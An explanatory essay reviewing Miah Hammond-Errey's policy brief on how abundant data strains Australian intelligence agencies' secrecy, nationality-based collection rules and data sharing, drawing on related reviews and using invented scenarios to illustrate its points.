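# Miah Hammond-Errey's "Secrecy, sovereignty and sharing": how data and emerging technologies change Australian intelligence

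## What is the report, and what evidence does it rest on?

*Secrecy, sovereignty and sharing*, by Miah Hammond-Errey, is a policy brief about how abundant data affects the work of Australia's intelligence agencies. The United States Studies Centre (USSC), a research centre at the University of Sydney, published it on 9 February 2023. The report makes three claims. First, very little is likely to stay secret forever, while the public expects more openness from the agencies. Second, digital communications often hide where a message began and who sent it, so agencies that face limits on collecting intelligence about Australians have trouble telling who is Australian. Third, the agencies' computer systems, buildings and habits make it harder to share data with one another, with ministers, or with the companies and universities whose help they now want. The report then makes five groups of recommendations,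 many of them for the government or for the intelligence agency that coordinates the others.

Hammond-Errey led analysis and communications work for the Australian federal government in Australia, Europe and Asia. She did so for seventeen years according to *Miah Hammond-Errey*, a profile from the Lowy Institute (a think tank in Sydney), or eighteen according to a page of the same name from the Royal United Services Institute (a think tank in London). She holds an Operations Medal for intelligence leadership. She wrote a PhD at Deakin University, ran the information operations team at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, and became founding director of the USSC's Emerging Technology Program. She later founded Strat Futures, an advisory company. Her background probably helped her get into agencies that seldom talk to researchers, but it also means that a former insider did the interviewing.

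### The ten agencies and the limits on them

Hammond-Errey defines intelligence as information collected, processed and analysed to support decisions about defence, foreign policy, security and other affairs of state. Six agencies long made up the Australian Intelligence Community (AIC). In 2017 a government-commissioned review found that the agencies performed very well individually and would do better as a group if the government integrated them more closely. The six then joined four others in the National Intelligence Community (NIC).

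| Agency | Main intelligence work | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Office of National Intelligence (ONI) | Leads and coordinates the NIC; writes assessments for the government | Older six |
| Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO) | Security intelligence, on threats such as terrorism and espionage | Older six |
| Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) | Human sources abroad | Older six |
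| Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) | Foreign communications; cyber security | Older six |
| Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation | Satellite imagery and mapping data | Older six |
| Defence Intelligence Organisation | Assessments of foreign military forces | Older six |
| Australian Federal Police (AFP) | Federal crime, including terrorism | Added four |
| Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission (ACIC) | Serious and organised crime | Added four |
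| Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre (AUSTRAC) | Money laundering and terrorist financing | Added four |
| Department of Home Affairs | Immigration and the border | Added four |

Australia has deliberately limited what each of these bodies may do. Hammond-Errey sets out five distinctions that do the limiting, and she takes them from the Richardson Review. As Ford (2025), in *Truth Telling, Trust, and Just Intelligence Theory*, explains, that review examined the laws that govern the NIC. Dennis Richardson, a former secretary of the Department of Defence, led it, and its findings came out in 2020. The distinctions are these:

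1. Security intelligence is separate from law enforcement. The Richardson Review's reason, which Ford quotes, is to avoid "the perception—or the reality—of a 'secret police'".
2. Collection is separate from assessment. For the most part, the agencies that gather secrets do not also tell the government what the secrets add up to.
3. Foreign intelligence is separate from security intelligence. ASIO has the second job, and agencies under a different statute, the Intelligence Services Act, collect the first.
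4. Operations inside Australia come under different rules from operations abroad.
5. Australians come under different rules from everyone else. An agency that collects foreign intelligence generally needs a minister's approval before it collects on an Australian.

None of these distinctions is absolute. ASIO both collects and assesses intelligence, for example, and agencies give one another technical help. Hammond-Errey accepts that the distinctions have arguably blurred but holds that Australia has ultimately upheld them.

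Abundant data does not affect all five equally. The rules about place and nationality become harder to apply because they depend on facts about a person that a piece of data may not contain. The word "sovereignty" in the title refers to this problem. In a 2023 talk at the Australian National University, which her podcast later released as *Big Data, Emerging Technology & National Security Decision-Making Lecture*, Hammond-Errey said "nationality" would have been slightly more accurate, but she wanted three words beginning with S. The rule separating police work from security intelligence determines who may do what. Abundant data does not make that rule harder to apply, though pooled data could make it easier to get around.

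### The big data landscape

All three claims rest on what Hammond-Errey calls the big data landscape, the combination of data abundance, digital connectivity and ubiquitous technology. The report mentions these features only briefly because she had already explained them in *Big data and national security*, a 2022 Lowy Institute paper for policymakers. In that paper, big data loosely means data too large for anyone to process by hand, though size matters less than the ability to search many data sets, combine them and check one against another.

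Data abundance is the vast and fast-growing volume of digital information in society. Hammond-Errey's example is the airline Qantas, which has 13 million frequent-flyer members. It collects their travel and identity documents, passport photographs, payment details, health and dietary information, and location, and it gets more data from social media and partner companies. She adds that Qantas is not a particularly large holder of data by global standards. Combining these records, each dull on its own, allows whoever holds them to infer beliefs, habits and weaknesses that the customer never disclosed. Almost all supposedly anonymous data can lead back to a named person.

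Digital connectivity is the ability to link people, places and ideas through networks. Its less visible part consists of billions of sensors in shops, hospitals, vehicles, public places and "smart" homes, many of which send data to other machines rather than to people. Machine-to-machine communication made up 40 per cent of the traffic in 2020. According to the paper, people and objects can hardly move about undetected as a result.

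Ubiquitous technology is the degree to which devices pervade people's lives, whether or not people notice them. The clearest example is the phone, which the average Australian used for five and a half hours a day. Another is contactless payment, which became nearly universal during the Covid-19 pandemic and leaves a record of each purchase.

The three features overlap, since a phone that pays for a coffee involves all of them. The term works well enough as a description, but it is not a measurement, and Hammond-Errey names no level of data or connection at which an agency's old methods stop working. Her Technology and Security lecture does give each feature a separate consequence for intelligence. Abundance means that records now exist of movements nobody used to record. Connectivity lets people collect and analyse those records as events happen. Ubiquity spreads weak points throughout society,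 which gives an adversary far more places to attack.

Hammond-Errey describes the landscape as the foundation for artificial intelligence and many other new technologies. In the lecture she explains that machine learning needs a great deal of training data, "the more the better". (The Lowy Institute paper instead counts AI as part of big data.) Interviewees included AI in a long list of the technologies that matter most to national security, along with synthetic biology, quantum computers, semiconductors and 5G networks. Most of what the report says about AI itself is forecasts by people who knew the agencies well. They say AI "will exacerbate" the difficulty of telling Australian data from foreign data and will further fracture the agencies' infrastructure. The report does not describe any AI system in use at an agency.

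### The interviews

The evidence comes from research at Deakin University between 2017 and 2021. Hammond-Errey interviewed senior and operational decision-makers and technologists in the national security and intelligence agencies, as well as some independent experts, largely former agency heads and technical specialists. She reports 47 interviewees, but it is unclear whether that number includes the independent experts. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that she brought a list of topics but followed the conversation where it went. All ten agencies in the National Intelligence Community (NIC) took part, as did the office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security (IGIS), the independent official who checks that the agencies act lawfully and properly. Each agency supplied between one and ten people. Hammond-Errey calls this the first known empirical research to cover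 the inner workings of every NIC agency.

This design is good for finding out what insiders see as a problem, and it is hard to think of a better one that an outside researcher could get permission for. People from all ten agencies told Hammond-Errey that they struggled to get digital information to ministers and other users in time. Agencies with such different jobs would be unlikely to share that complaint if it had no basis.

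The interviews are much weaker evidence of how common or serious a problem is. The 47 interviewees came from ten agencies and the oversight office, an average of about four for each body, and at least one agency was represented by a single person. The report does not explain how the interviewees were chosen. For instance, it describes many processes as still manual, with staff passing on printed copies and disks, but gives no information on what share of intelligence travelled that way, how many hours were lost, or whether a warning ever arrived too late as a result. It uses phrases such as "a common theme" instead of counts, and quotes very little of what the interviewees said.

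The mix of interviewees also matters, because most produced intelligence, and people who do that have an ordinary interest in better equipment and closer access to ministers. Including the office of the IGIS gives some balance. The report's account of its method mentions no ministers, who receive the intelligence, and no members of the public, whose data is at issue. Hammond-Errey also set aside problems that the agencies share with many other industries, such as finding technical staff, so the lack of discussion of recruitment doesn't mean that recruitment was going well.

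The timing of the research is another difficulty. The NIC was still taking shape while the research ran, and ONI, its coordinating agency, began work only in December 2018. Someone who complained in 2018 about links between the six older agencies and the four added ones was describing a community about a year old, and might have said something different by 2021. The report does not date the remarks it relies on, though it acknowledges that sharing "is no doubt improving". The research also ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about ten weeks before the report appeared, so no interviewee could have had it in mind. In a lecture later in 2023, Hammond-Errey said that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, while the telephone had taken 75 years.

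### One project, five publications

The report, published in February 2023, is one of several publications based on the same research. The first was the doctoral thesis, *Big Data and National Security: Impacts for Intelligence*. A Lowy Institute paper followed in 2022. It covers what hostile states and large technology companies can do with data, while the report covers the intelligence agencies themselves. A journal article came later in 2023 and a book in January 2024. Because all of these works draw on the same interviews, agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

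Hammond-Errey's article *Big data, emerging technologies and the characteristics of 'good intelligence'* moves from the agencies' difficulties to the intelligence they are trying to produce. She concludes from the 47 interviews that good intelligence has six characteristics: it is timely, purposeful, actionable, accurate and unbiased, and it adds value for its intended audience. Much of this was already in the older literature, and she finds that it all still holds when data is abundant. In a commentary for the United States Studies Centre, she adds that participants from every agency broadly agreed on the characteristics, although the way to achieve them often varied between agencies.

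Even when people agree on what good intelligence is, they still need a way to recognise it. In *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, Riehle (2025), a counterintelligence analyst in the US government for more than thirty years, examines three tests that intelligence services have tried and finds none of them foolproof. He does not discuss Hammond-Errey's work.

One test is to grade a product against professional standards, such as clear argument and an honest account of uncertainty. American evaluators score samples of finished analysis from 0 to 3 on each standard. They don't grade accuracy because it is hard to judge. Critics warn that tired graders may score mechanically.

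Another method is to check later whether the forecasts came true. In 1951 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee reviewed 36 of its own assessments of communist intentions and marked 25 as proved correct, three as incorrect and eight as not yet proved incorrect. This tally makes its record look better than it was, because the committee had missed both the Berlin Blockade and the North Korean attack on the South. It also admitted wording some judgements so loosely that they left a wide margin for error. Even a good warning can be marked as incorrect, because a government that acts on it may prevent the event.

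The last test is whether a decision-maker acted on the product. In October 1990 an American estimate correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year and that violence would follow. It had little effect on policy. Senior officials were busy with the Soviet Union, and two of them already considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia.

Riehle thinks all three tests can identify work that comes close to the ideal, and that agencies can learn from the results. His argument still limits what anyone can conclude from the interviews. Hammond-Errey's six characteristics fall across all three tests. Accuracy, for example, belongs to the second, and usefulness to a reader belongs largely to the third. Practitioners can sincerely agree that intelligence must be accurate without knowing how often theirs is. If the agencies have no dependable measure of quality, their staff can say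 that data has made the work harder, but they cannot easily show that it has made the product worse or that a new computer system would improve it.

Hammond-Errey's book, *Big Data, Emerging Technologies and Intelligence* (2024), includes material that the report leaves out, such as quotations from the interviewees. One interviewee, whom Ford quotes, said that an agency can now "build up a profile of an individual to a fairly detailed level", provided it has the right data and analytical tools. Including that condition makes the limits of the claim clear, which a summary of themes seldom does.

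Its seven chapters begin with the big data landscape and the technologies that grow out of it, and the fourth covers intelligence in practice. Three others go well beyond the report. *Big Data Landscape: New Social Harms and National Security Threats* starts from a worry that almost all participants raised, that near-complete data about people's lives exists and companies have the best tools for analysing it. Many more actors can now carry out surveillance and profiling that once took the resources of a state. In *Data and Privacy*, Hammond-Errey reports that every participant brought up privacy without prompting, which is the closest she comes to giving a count. *Ethics and Bias* records that practitioners wanted clear ethical boundaries for the use of big data.

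The remaining two chapters build directly on the report. The last, on trust, transparency and legitimacy, develops the report's call for a new balance between secrecy and openness. Interviewees meant different things by trust. Ford reports that people from the AFP and ASIO, which work among the Australian public, talked about it most and tied it to preventing harm, while others spoke of a social contract under which the government keeps people safe. The second chapter, *Big Data Landscape Challenges Fundamental Intelligence Principles and Practices*, covers the same topics as the report's arguments about secrecy and jurisdiction. In it, Hammond-Errey also says she expects many of her themes to apply in other democracies, but interviews about one country's agencies cannot test this.

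## Can intelligence agencies pool their data and still keep secrets?

Hammond-Errey distinguishes the secrecy of collection, the secrecy of information an agency already holds, and the secrecy agencies must maintain when governments publish or share more of their intelligence. Abundant data affects each of these kinds of secrecy differently.

Secrecy about collection can mean hiding that collection is happening, as when police search a house under a warrant that lets them tell the occupant later. It can also mean hiding what the equipment can do. Australia acknowledges that ASD intercepts foreign communications but doesn't reveal which ones the agency can access. Often an agency has to hide both, because it wants nobody to know that it is using a particular capability against a particular target.

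Agencies protect secret information by compartmenting it, which means limiting access to each body of information to a small approved group so that one breach exposes little. Australia does this partly by giving disciplines such as signals intelligence and human intelligence to different agencies. It then restricts access further, to the small group of people working on a particular issue.

Releasing intelligence to the public creates a different problem, because a government wants to reveal what it knows without revealing how it knows it. The United States released an assessment of Russia's activities in the 2016 presidential election, and rapidly declassified intelligence in the days before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In a submission to the 2024 Independent Intelligence Review, the USSC quotes Susan Gordon, a former deputy head of the US intelligence community, who traces this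 practice to Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. She says the leaks showed that the agencies were bad at explaining themselves, because they had never had to. The next year, an American mapping agency found that it could help contain Ebola by releasing some of its imagery. Australia has been more reserved. Its agencies helped assess the risk of letting the Chinese company Huawei into the national broadband network, but the government did not publish the assessment. Heather Smith and Richard Maude, who led the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2024 Independent Intelligence Review* (2025), recommended that ONI and the policy agencies develop a policy for declassifying and releasing intelligence.

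### How long does a secret have to last?

A terrorism investigation needs secrecy until the authorities act. Legislation already sets out most of the powers that the federal police, the criminal intelligence commission and the security service ASIO can use in these investigations, so their secrets are specific to the case and soon go out of date. Collection on a foreign weapons programme, by contrast, relies mostly on methods that the law doesn't list, and agencies need to hide those methods for as long as they hope to use them. Human intelligence abroad falls in between. Some operations stop being sensitive after a while, but Hammond-Errey holds that an agency must keep protecting the name of anyone it has recruited to inform on their own country.

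These examples fit poorly with the report's most sweeping claim, that "very little is likely to remain secret forever". Hammond-Errey does not count leaks or compare how long secrets last now with how long they used to. The claim is also hard to disprove, because "forever" sets no date, and a secret may not need to last that long. Sixty years is probably long enough to keep an agent's name hidden, for example.

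There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that some kinds of collection have become harder to hide. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *2017 Independent Intelligence Review*, Michael L'Estrange and Stephen Merchant point to the spread of surveillance technology in cities and to better ways of verifying identity, both of which make it harder for an officer to work abroad under a false identity. But they also say that strong encryption is spreading quickly and that the people and governments that agencies want to watch have more ways to conceal what they are doing.

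The sentence does support ranking secrets, because agencies that cannot protect everything indefinitely have to decide what most needs protection and for how long. Hammond-Errey draws roughly this conclusion in her Technology and Security lecture, where she says that the difficulty of keeping secrets makes it more important what governments choose to collect and protect. The Strategist's *Australia's classification system must balance secrecy and usability* adds a practical reason to be selective, which is that officials who classify too much at high levels spread their resources thinly and make it harder to protect the material that matters.

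The ranking would have to apply to the parts of a case, not just to the whole case. Suppose police arrest a terrorism suspect after a tip from an intercepted foreign message. The investigation stops being secret when the case reaches court, but the method of interception might need protection for another twenty years, and a careless description of the investigation could reveal it.

### Does public information make secret collection less valuable?

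Hammond-Errey does not think governments should spend less on finding out secrets, even if few secrets last. Open-source intelligence (OSINT), which agencies make from publicly or commercially available information, can now answer many questions. She suggests that this may make secret collection more valuable "because so much is knowable in the public domain". What remains unknown is more likely to be something that somebody is working hard to hide. She thinks agencies gain most by combining open and secret sources, for example when a public source shows where to look and a secret one shows what is happening there.

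This is plausible, but it applies only to questions that public sources cannot answer. A secret image of an airfield loses some of its value when a commercial satellite image shows the same airfield. So the argument supports moving secret collection towards the hardest targets, but it does not show that agencies need more secret collection overall. L'Estrange and Merchant similarly think that countries need secret intelligence against secretive adversaries, but that information deserves no special status merely because an agency obtained it secretly.

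### The conflict between analysis and compartmenting

The hardest problem is how to handle the information that agencies already hold. A name in a travel record may mean nothing until an analyst also finds it in a payment record. Compartmenting prevents that comparison by keeping the records apart and limiting who can see each one. Joining the records makes the comparison possible, but it also creates a larger store for a spy or a disaffected employee to steal from.

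The ten NIC agencies had about 7,000 staff in 2017. Suppose each agency had 700 staff and one data set, all of equal size and value. If the agencies keep their data apart, nobody can make any of the 45 possible comparisons between two data sets, and a dishonest employee can steal only one set. If they pool the data and give all staff access, all 45 comparisons become possible, but each record is open to 7,000 people instead of 700. The same dishonest employee can now steal all ten sets, so the expected loss from that employee rises tenfold.

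No agency would let everyone see everything, and pooling data doesn't require it, so the problem is partly soluble. A computer could search all ten data sets and show each analyst only the results he or she is approved to see. The danger would then lie in the software that enforces those limits and in the few administrators who can override them. In a related point, the USSC submission links the risk of a vast leak particularly to pooled data with poor access controls.

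In 2017, L'Estrange and Merchant reported that agencies were moving from "monitoring" the communications of narrowly defined targets to "mining" many data sets for insights and warnings. They wanted a shared computing environment that would let agencies exchange data and analyse it together, and pointed to a common system that the US agencies were building. But they also warned that big data had made breaches more likely and more serious, since one person could now move a lot of information quickly and discreetly. The disclosures by Snowden and by WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, had compromised capabilities, put lives in danger and made companies less willing to cooperate.

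Hammond-Errey cites L'Estrange and Merchant's review for the stronger claim that holding and connecting large data sets directly challenges compartmenting. The review's passages on breaches don't go quite that far. They explain why a leak from a large store is worse, but don't explicitly connect this with the proposal to build one. L'Estrange and Merchant did keep a place for compartments, at least in sensitive cases of espionage and foreign interference, where they expected the head of ASIO to continue dealing directly and exclusively with the prime minister. *Big Data Landscape Challenges Fundamental Intelligence Principles and Practices*, the book's chapter on this subject, adds that agencies use compartments to comply with the law as well as to prevent leaks, so removing one for the sake of analysis may also remove a legal safeguard.

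### How the agencies actually shared data

The interviewees described an intelligence community that was far from pooling its data. Staff shared material by passing on printed copies and disks or by emailing group inboxes. No email or video conferencing system reached all ten agencies, and interviewees told Hammond-Errey that many of the computer systems were not fit for use across the whole community.

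The worst gap was between the six older agencies, which work largely at Secret and Top Secret, and the four newer ones, which work largely at Protected, a lower classification. Each level has its own rules about who gets access, how long the agency stores the data, how robust the system must be and how isolated it must be from the internet. Engineers deliberately made it difficult, and in some cases impossible, to move information between the levels. This is a sensible way to keep Top Secret documents off ordinary office networks, but it also means that a new analytical tool or AI system can't run across all ten agencies without changes to the technology, the security rules and the way people work.

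L'Estrange and Merchant had found the same boundary before the interviews were complete. They judged that computer connections among the older six agencies worked well but that those to the other agencies needed upgrading. They spoke to ministers and policy departments as well as the agencies, so their agreement with the interviewees makes it more likely that the problem was real. They gave ONI the job of fixing it. According to the USSC, the data-sharing environment they asked for "had yet to eventuate" during the research.

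An invented example shows what this can mean in practice. Suppose AUSTRAC, the financial intelligence agency, notices that a furniture importer in Brisbane has paid 90,000 dollars to a trading firm abroad that sells industrial pumps. Separately, ASD has intercepted a message in which the manager of that firm tells a buyer for a foreign weapons programme that the money from Australia has arrived. Either record alone could easily be innocent or too vague to use. Together they suggest that somebody in Brisbane is helping to pay for a weapons programme. Several things could stop the agencies from putting them together:

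1. Neither analyst knows that the other record exists. Unless the agencies share an index of what they hold, the AUSTRAC analyst has no particular reason to ask ASD about this firm.
2. The records sit on systems that do not connect. AUSTRAC's is probably at Protected and ASD's at Top Secret, so somebody may have to carry a disk or a printed page between them.
3. The intercept may belong to a compartment that the AUSTRAC analyst has no approval to enter. Even the answer "yes, we have something on that firm" would tell her that ASD can probably read its messages.
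4. The details may not match. AUSTRAC has a registered company name and an account number, while the people in the intercepted message may use a nickname and mention no account at all.
5. The importer is Australian, which limits what ASD may do with information about it.

The agencies could reduce the risk by sending the payment record to ASD instead of sending the intercept to AUSTRAC, since the payment record reveals nothing about ASD's methods. But AUSTRAC does not know which payment matters, so it would have to send a very large number of records, most of them about people who have done nothing wrong, and it might never learn whether any were useful.

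### Would the proposed remedies resolve the conflict?

Hammond-Errey recommends that ONI set up a task force to speed up secure and simple digital exchange across the NIC, including between the Top Secret and Protected levels. ASD would probably do much of the technical work. She insists that all the agencies agree, because an exchange that some refuse to use will fail. In the Brisbane case, the task force would deal with the disks and printed pages but would not decide whether the AUSTRAC analyst should learn about the intercept. A faster connection makes that decision more urgent.

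She also wants shared classified buildings in major cities, with larger meeting rooms, desks that staff from any agency can use, and secure communications. These might do more to ease the conflict between sharing and secrecy than the task force would. An AUSTRAC analyst with the right clearance could sit down with the ASD analyst and compare the two records, without either agency copying its database to the other. Only one more person would gain access to the compartment. But two people can compare only a few dozen cases this way, and they still need a reason to meet.

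Other recommendations concern the politics of secrecy and would not change how the agencies store their data. Hammond-Errey proposes that the National Security College at the Australian National University teach federal parliamentarians about the tension between secrecy and transparency, and that state and territory parliaments offer similar teaching to new members. Politicians who understand why an agent's name needs longer protection than a finished investigation may be less likely to release information that should stay secret. She also wants governments to limit their secret capabilities to what the public would reasonably expect and, where they cannot, to explain the threat.

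Oversight bears more directly on pooled data. Hammond-Errey found little technical oversight across the whole NIC and little technical support for the oversight bodies. She asks the government to clarify the powers of the IGIS and to consider giving the office more powers and resources, especially for the four newer agencies and the use of big data. She also asks it to consider the role of the parliamentary committee on intelligence. An advisory board from industry and universities would give technical advice to the agencies and their overseers. An inspector who understands the systems could check who has searched a pooled database and whether they had a lawful reason. That would discourage misuse by staff but do much less against a foreign intelligence service that had broken in.

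These measures mostly ease sharing. The USSC submission deals more directly with the conflict between security and analysis. It treats the balance between them as a judgement that the agencies have to keep revising as technology changes, and it recommends better risk assessment and stronger controls against major breaches. It suggests that each agency first adopt common rules for storing information and granting access to it, and that the agencies could then build an NIC-wide arrangement on those rules. This order makes sense because two agencies can safely connect their data only if they agree on what an approval to see it means. Smith and Maude later asked the agencies to prioritise cataloguing their data, which would help with the first barrier in the Brisbane case.

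The submission also suggests that all ten agencies use a single cloud provider, preferably an Australian-controlled one. That would make security standards more consistent and give the agencies more bargaining power with the provider. But it could also recreate the original problem, since a serious flaw in the provider's systems might expose all ten agencies at once.

The ranking of secrets could help here, although Hammond-Errey does not apply it this way. Agencies could pool the material that would do the least lasting damage if it leaked, such as company registrations and open-source data, and keep the names of recruited agents out of the pool. Some valuable connections would then stay hidden, because the most sensitive records sometimes explain all the others.

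Technology may ease that problem. *The Case for Cooperation* (2022), by Jake Harrington and Riley McCabe of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, considers a "data lake", a common store that American and British agencies would fill automatically. Harrington and McCabe conclude that existing law rules it out. They suggest using privacy-enhancing technologies instead, which let people analyse data without having unrestricted access to it. One of these, homomorphic encryption, allows a computer to make calculations on data while it remains encrypted. AUSTRAC and ASD could in principle use such methods to find out which account numbers they both hold without showing each other the rest. Harrington and McCabe expect the infrastructure and oversight to take a great deal of work. Even with a perfect system, AUSTRAC would learn from any match that ASD had information about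 the account, so somebody would have to decide beforehand who was allowed to see the matches.

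## Whose data may the agencies collect, and with whom should they share it?

An agency that wants to link a foreign intercept to a payment from Brisbane faces a legal problem as well as a technical one, because one of the parties is Australian. Hammond-Errey calls this the problem of sovereignty, though she later preferred "nationality". Neither word quite matches the law. Australia's *Intelligence Services Act 2001* governs the three agencies that collect foreign intelligence: ASIS, ASD and the Australian Geospatial-Intelligence Organisation. It gives special protection to any "Australian person", meaning a citizen or a permanent resident. A company incorporated in Australia also counts, unless a foreign government or foreign individuals control it.

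Hammond-Errey's argument runs as follows:

1. Agencies that collect foreign intelligence may not normally collect on Australians, or inside Australia, without a minister's approval.
2. They therefore have to judge whether a person or a piece of data is Australian.
3. Digital communications often hide where a message began, which countries it passed through and who sent it.
4. So the agencies find it harder to obey the law, and harder to assure the government and the public that they are obeying it.

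A landline connected two known places, but a person today may use a phone, a laptop and a work tablet, with accounts run by companies in several countries. In her Technology and Security lecture, Hammond-Errey says some agencies call the task of gathering data in these conditions "collecting compliantly". She also asks what sovereignty means in a country with many dual nationals.

### What the law requires

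An agency needs authorisation when it sets out to produce intelligence on an Australian person. If it is following a foreign arms dealer and happens to overhear an Australian, it has not broken this rule. The claim that agencies need approval to collect on Australians is therefore roughly right, but too broad.

Parliament narrowed the rule further in 2021. According to the explanatory memorandum for the *National Security Legislation Amendment (Comprehensive Review and Other Measures No. 1) Bill* (2021), the three agencies would need approval only to use "covert and intrusive" methods, which include anything ASIO would need a warrant to do inside Australia.

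Before approving the collection of intelligence on a particular Australian, the minister must be satisfied that the person is, or is likely to be, involved in one of nine kinds of activity. These include acting for a foreign power, helping to spread weapons of mass destruction and putting somebody's safety at serious risk. If the approval is sought because of a threat to security, the Attorney-General must also agree. An approval lasts up to six months, and the minister can renew it.

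The 2021 changes also let a minister approve collection on a class of Australians involved with a listed terrorist organisation, and Parliament has since extended this to those involved with state sponsors of terrorism. The government argued that class approvals would help agencies find people they had been unable to identify. An agency can now start from a group without knowing all of its members. It must still list each Australian it intends to collect on and explain why that person belongs to the class, so it still has to determine who is Australian.

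### A dual national in Milan

Imagine that Elena, who is both Australian and Italian, lives in Milan and uses a messaging service owned by a company in Dubai. ASD is intercepting the messages of an arms broker in Cyprus, who is not Australian. Elena writes to him in Italian from an Italian number.

ASD needs no approval at this point, because its target is the broker. But it must follow the Australian Signals Directorate's *Rules to Protect the Privacy of Australians 2021* in deciding how to treat what it has learned about Elena. Under these rules, when it is unclear whether someone is Australian, ASD presumes that a person in Australia is Australian and that a person outside Australia is not. Evidence to the contrary overrides either presumption, and can come from the content of a message or the context in which ASD collected it. ASD therefore presumes that Elena is foreign.

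A month later she tells the broker that she has to renew her Australian passport, so the presumption no longer applies. ASD may keep the information about her only if its work requires this or another law allows it, and it must meet further conditions before sharing the information. It also has to tell the IGIS about the mistake and what it has done to protect her privacy. To intercept Elena's own account, it needs authorisation from the defence minister. If she flies to Melbourne, intercepting her calls there is ordinarily ASIO's job, and ASIO needs a warrant to do it.

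Elena's Italian citizenship doesn't change this, because the Act protects every Australian citizen, including those with other citizenships. It only makes the evidence more misleading, since an Italian identity card proves that she is Italian but doesn't show whether she is also Australian.

### How far do the presumptions help?

Hammond-Errey does not discuss these presumptions in the report, although the Australian Signals Directorate's *Rules to Protect the Privacy of Australians 2012* already contained them. ASIS's *Privacy Rules* and the rules of the Defence Intelligence Organisation (2023) contain them too. Leaving them out makes the agencies look more helpless than they are, because an analyst who can't tell a sender's nationality still has a rule to follow.

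The rule infers nationality from location, but digital communications can hide location too. An Australian in Perth who sends his internet traffic through a server in Milan will appear to be in Italy, so ASD may wrongly presume that he is foreign. If ASD does not know where he is, neither presumption applies. The rules also cover only what an agency keeps and passes on, and do not give it permission to collect data.

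Suppose ASD holds information on 10,000 account holders who appear to be abroad and whose nationality is unclear, and 100 of them are Australian. Presuming that they are all foreign is correct 99 per cent of the time but wrong about 100 people. If evidence later shows that 20 of them are Australian, the IGIS learns of 20 mistakes, while ASD goes on treating the other 80 as foreigners. A low number of reported mistakes could therefore mean that the presumption works well or that ASD seldom discovers its errors.

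Hammond-Errey is inconsistent about how hard it is to tell nationality from data. In the body of the report, Hammond-Errey writes that it is "not always possible" to do so from small pieces of data, which is easy to accept. The conclusion has a stronger claim, that it is "simply no longer possible to identify nationality from data or location alone". This is partly wrong, since some data, such as a scanned passport, does show nationality. It also presents an old limit as new, since a call from Jakarta never proved that the caller was Indonesian.

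Abundant data can make a single message harder to place but a person easier to identify. The report misses that checking whether Elena is entitled to an Australian's protection could intrude on her far more than reading one message to an arms broker, because ASD might have to search her travel, payment and family records. ASD's published rules do not set out how hard it should look before relying on a presumption.

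### Why Australia kept the distinction

The Richardson Review dealt with much of this argument before Hammond-Errey published the report. In The Strategist's *Richardson intelligence review much more than an 'inside job'* (2021), Peter Edwards recounts that people who wanted looser rules cited dual citizenship, Australians fighting abroad and instant worldwide communication. Richardson rejected their case and spent three chapters defending the distinctions between foreign and security intelligence, between operations at home and abroad, and between Australians and others.

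His main reason was that the rules are worth the inconvenience because they are "the guardians of valuable principles". He complained that too many people in the agencies knew the law but not the reasons for it. He also doubted that the inconvenience was always large. One agency with more than 1,000 staff asked for a change because of the "administrative burden", but the work took up eight-tenths of one person's job.

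The government agreed to keep the distinction between Australians and others. It reasoned that the agencies depend on the Australian public's confidence, so ministers who answer to that public should decide whether to spy on an Australian. It also conceded that the internet had made it harder to separate activities at home from those abroad, and would continue to do so.

Carne (2025), in *Implementing Australia's Comprehensive Review of the Legal Framework*, criticises Richardson, a former head of ASIO, for consulting mostly agencies, officials and ministers and very few outside experts. Carne thinks this favoured outcomes that would suit the intelligence community. That is a fair worry about the review as a whole, but it makes Richardson's conclusion on nationality more persuasive, because there he refused what some of the agencies wanted.

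Hammond-Errey doesn't want to abolish the distinction either. She calls nationality "a critical distinction" and ties it to democracy and the privacy of Australians. But she argues that agencies will struggle to apply it. Richardson's reasons for keeping the distinction do not show that agencies can apply it.

A terrorist attack at Bondi in Sydney later brought the rule back into public discussion. Michael West Media, an Australian news site, explained the limits on ASIS and ASD in an article about the attackers, a father and son who had spent almost a month in the southern Philippines shortly before the attack. According to the government, as reported in J-Wire's *Government responds to interim Bondi royal commission recommendations*, the interim report found that existing laws had not stopped agencies from acting to detect or prevent the attack, and that no urgent changes to the law were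 necessary. That finding covers the legal framework in general, so it is only weak evidence about the nationality rule, but it does not support the idea that the rule had hindered the agencies.

### Data that companies hold

Companies own much of the data that could identify somebody or reveal their plans. In the lecture, Hammond-Errey says that technological capability is now largely in industry and society, outside the government's control. A few large companies hold the critical data sets and the tools for analysing them. The agencies therefore need to combine their own data with data held by others.

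One way to do this is through indicators, which are events analysts would expect to see if a suspected situation were developing. AUSTRAC has long worked with industry on indicators for financial crime, but Hammond-Errey says the approach is fairly new to some other agencies. She suggests developing indicators of radicalisation, for example, and matching large data sets, "such as purchase lists for weapons or chemicals", with intelligence holdings, ideally in real time.

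The attraction is speed. If a man ASIO already suspects of planning a bombing buys a large amount of hydrogen peroxide on Tuesday morning, ASIO would want to know by Tuesday afternoon, because a monthly report could arrive after the attack.

But the match requires comparing every buyer with the agency's records, and nearly all the buyers are innocent. Suppose Australians make 200,000 purchases of a chemical each year, ten of them by people who intend to make a bomb. If a system catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, perhaps because of similar names or old addresses, it produces about 2,000 false alarms, and only about one alert in 250 is right. Better identity checks would reduce the false alarms, but they wouldn't help find a bomb-maker unknown to every agency, because there would be no record to match.

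Somebody also has to hold both the shops' sales records and ASIO's list. If the shops send their records to ASIO, it receives the names of thousands of people it has no reason to suspect, and if ASIO sends its list to the shops, it reveals whom it is watching. The encrypted matching that Harrington and McCabe suggest for American and British agencies might reduce both risks, but officials would still have to decide which products to cover, what counts as a match and how long to keep the records. Hammond-Errey does not settle these questions or specify which agency would run the system or under what law.

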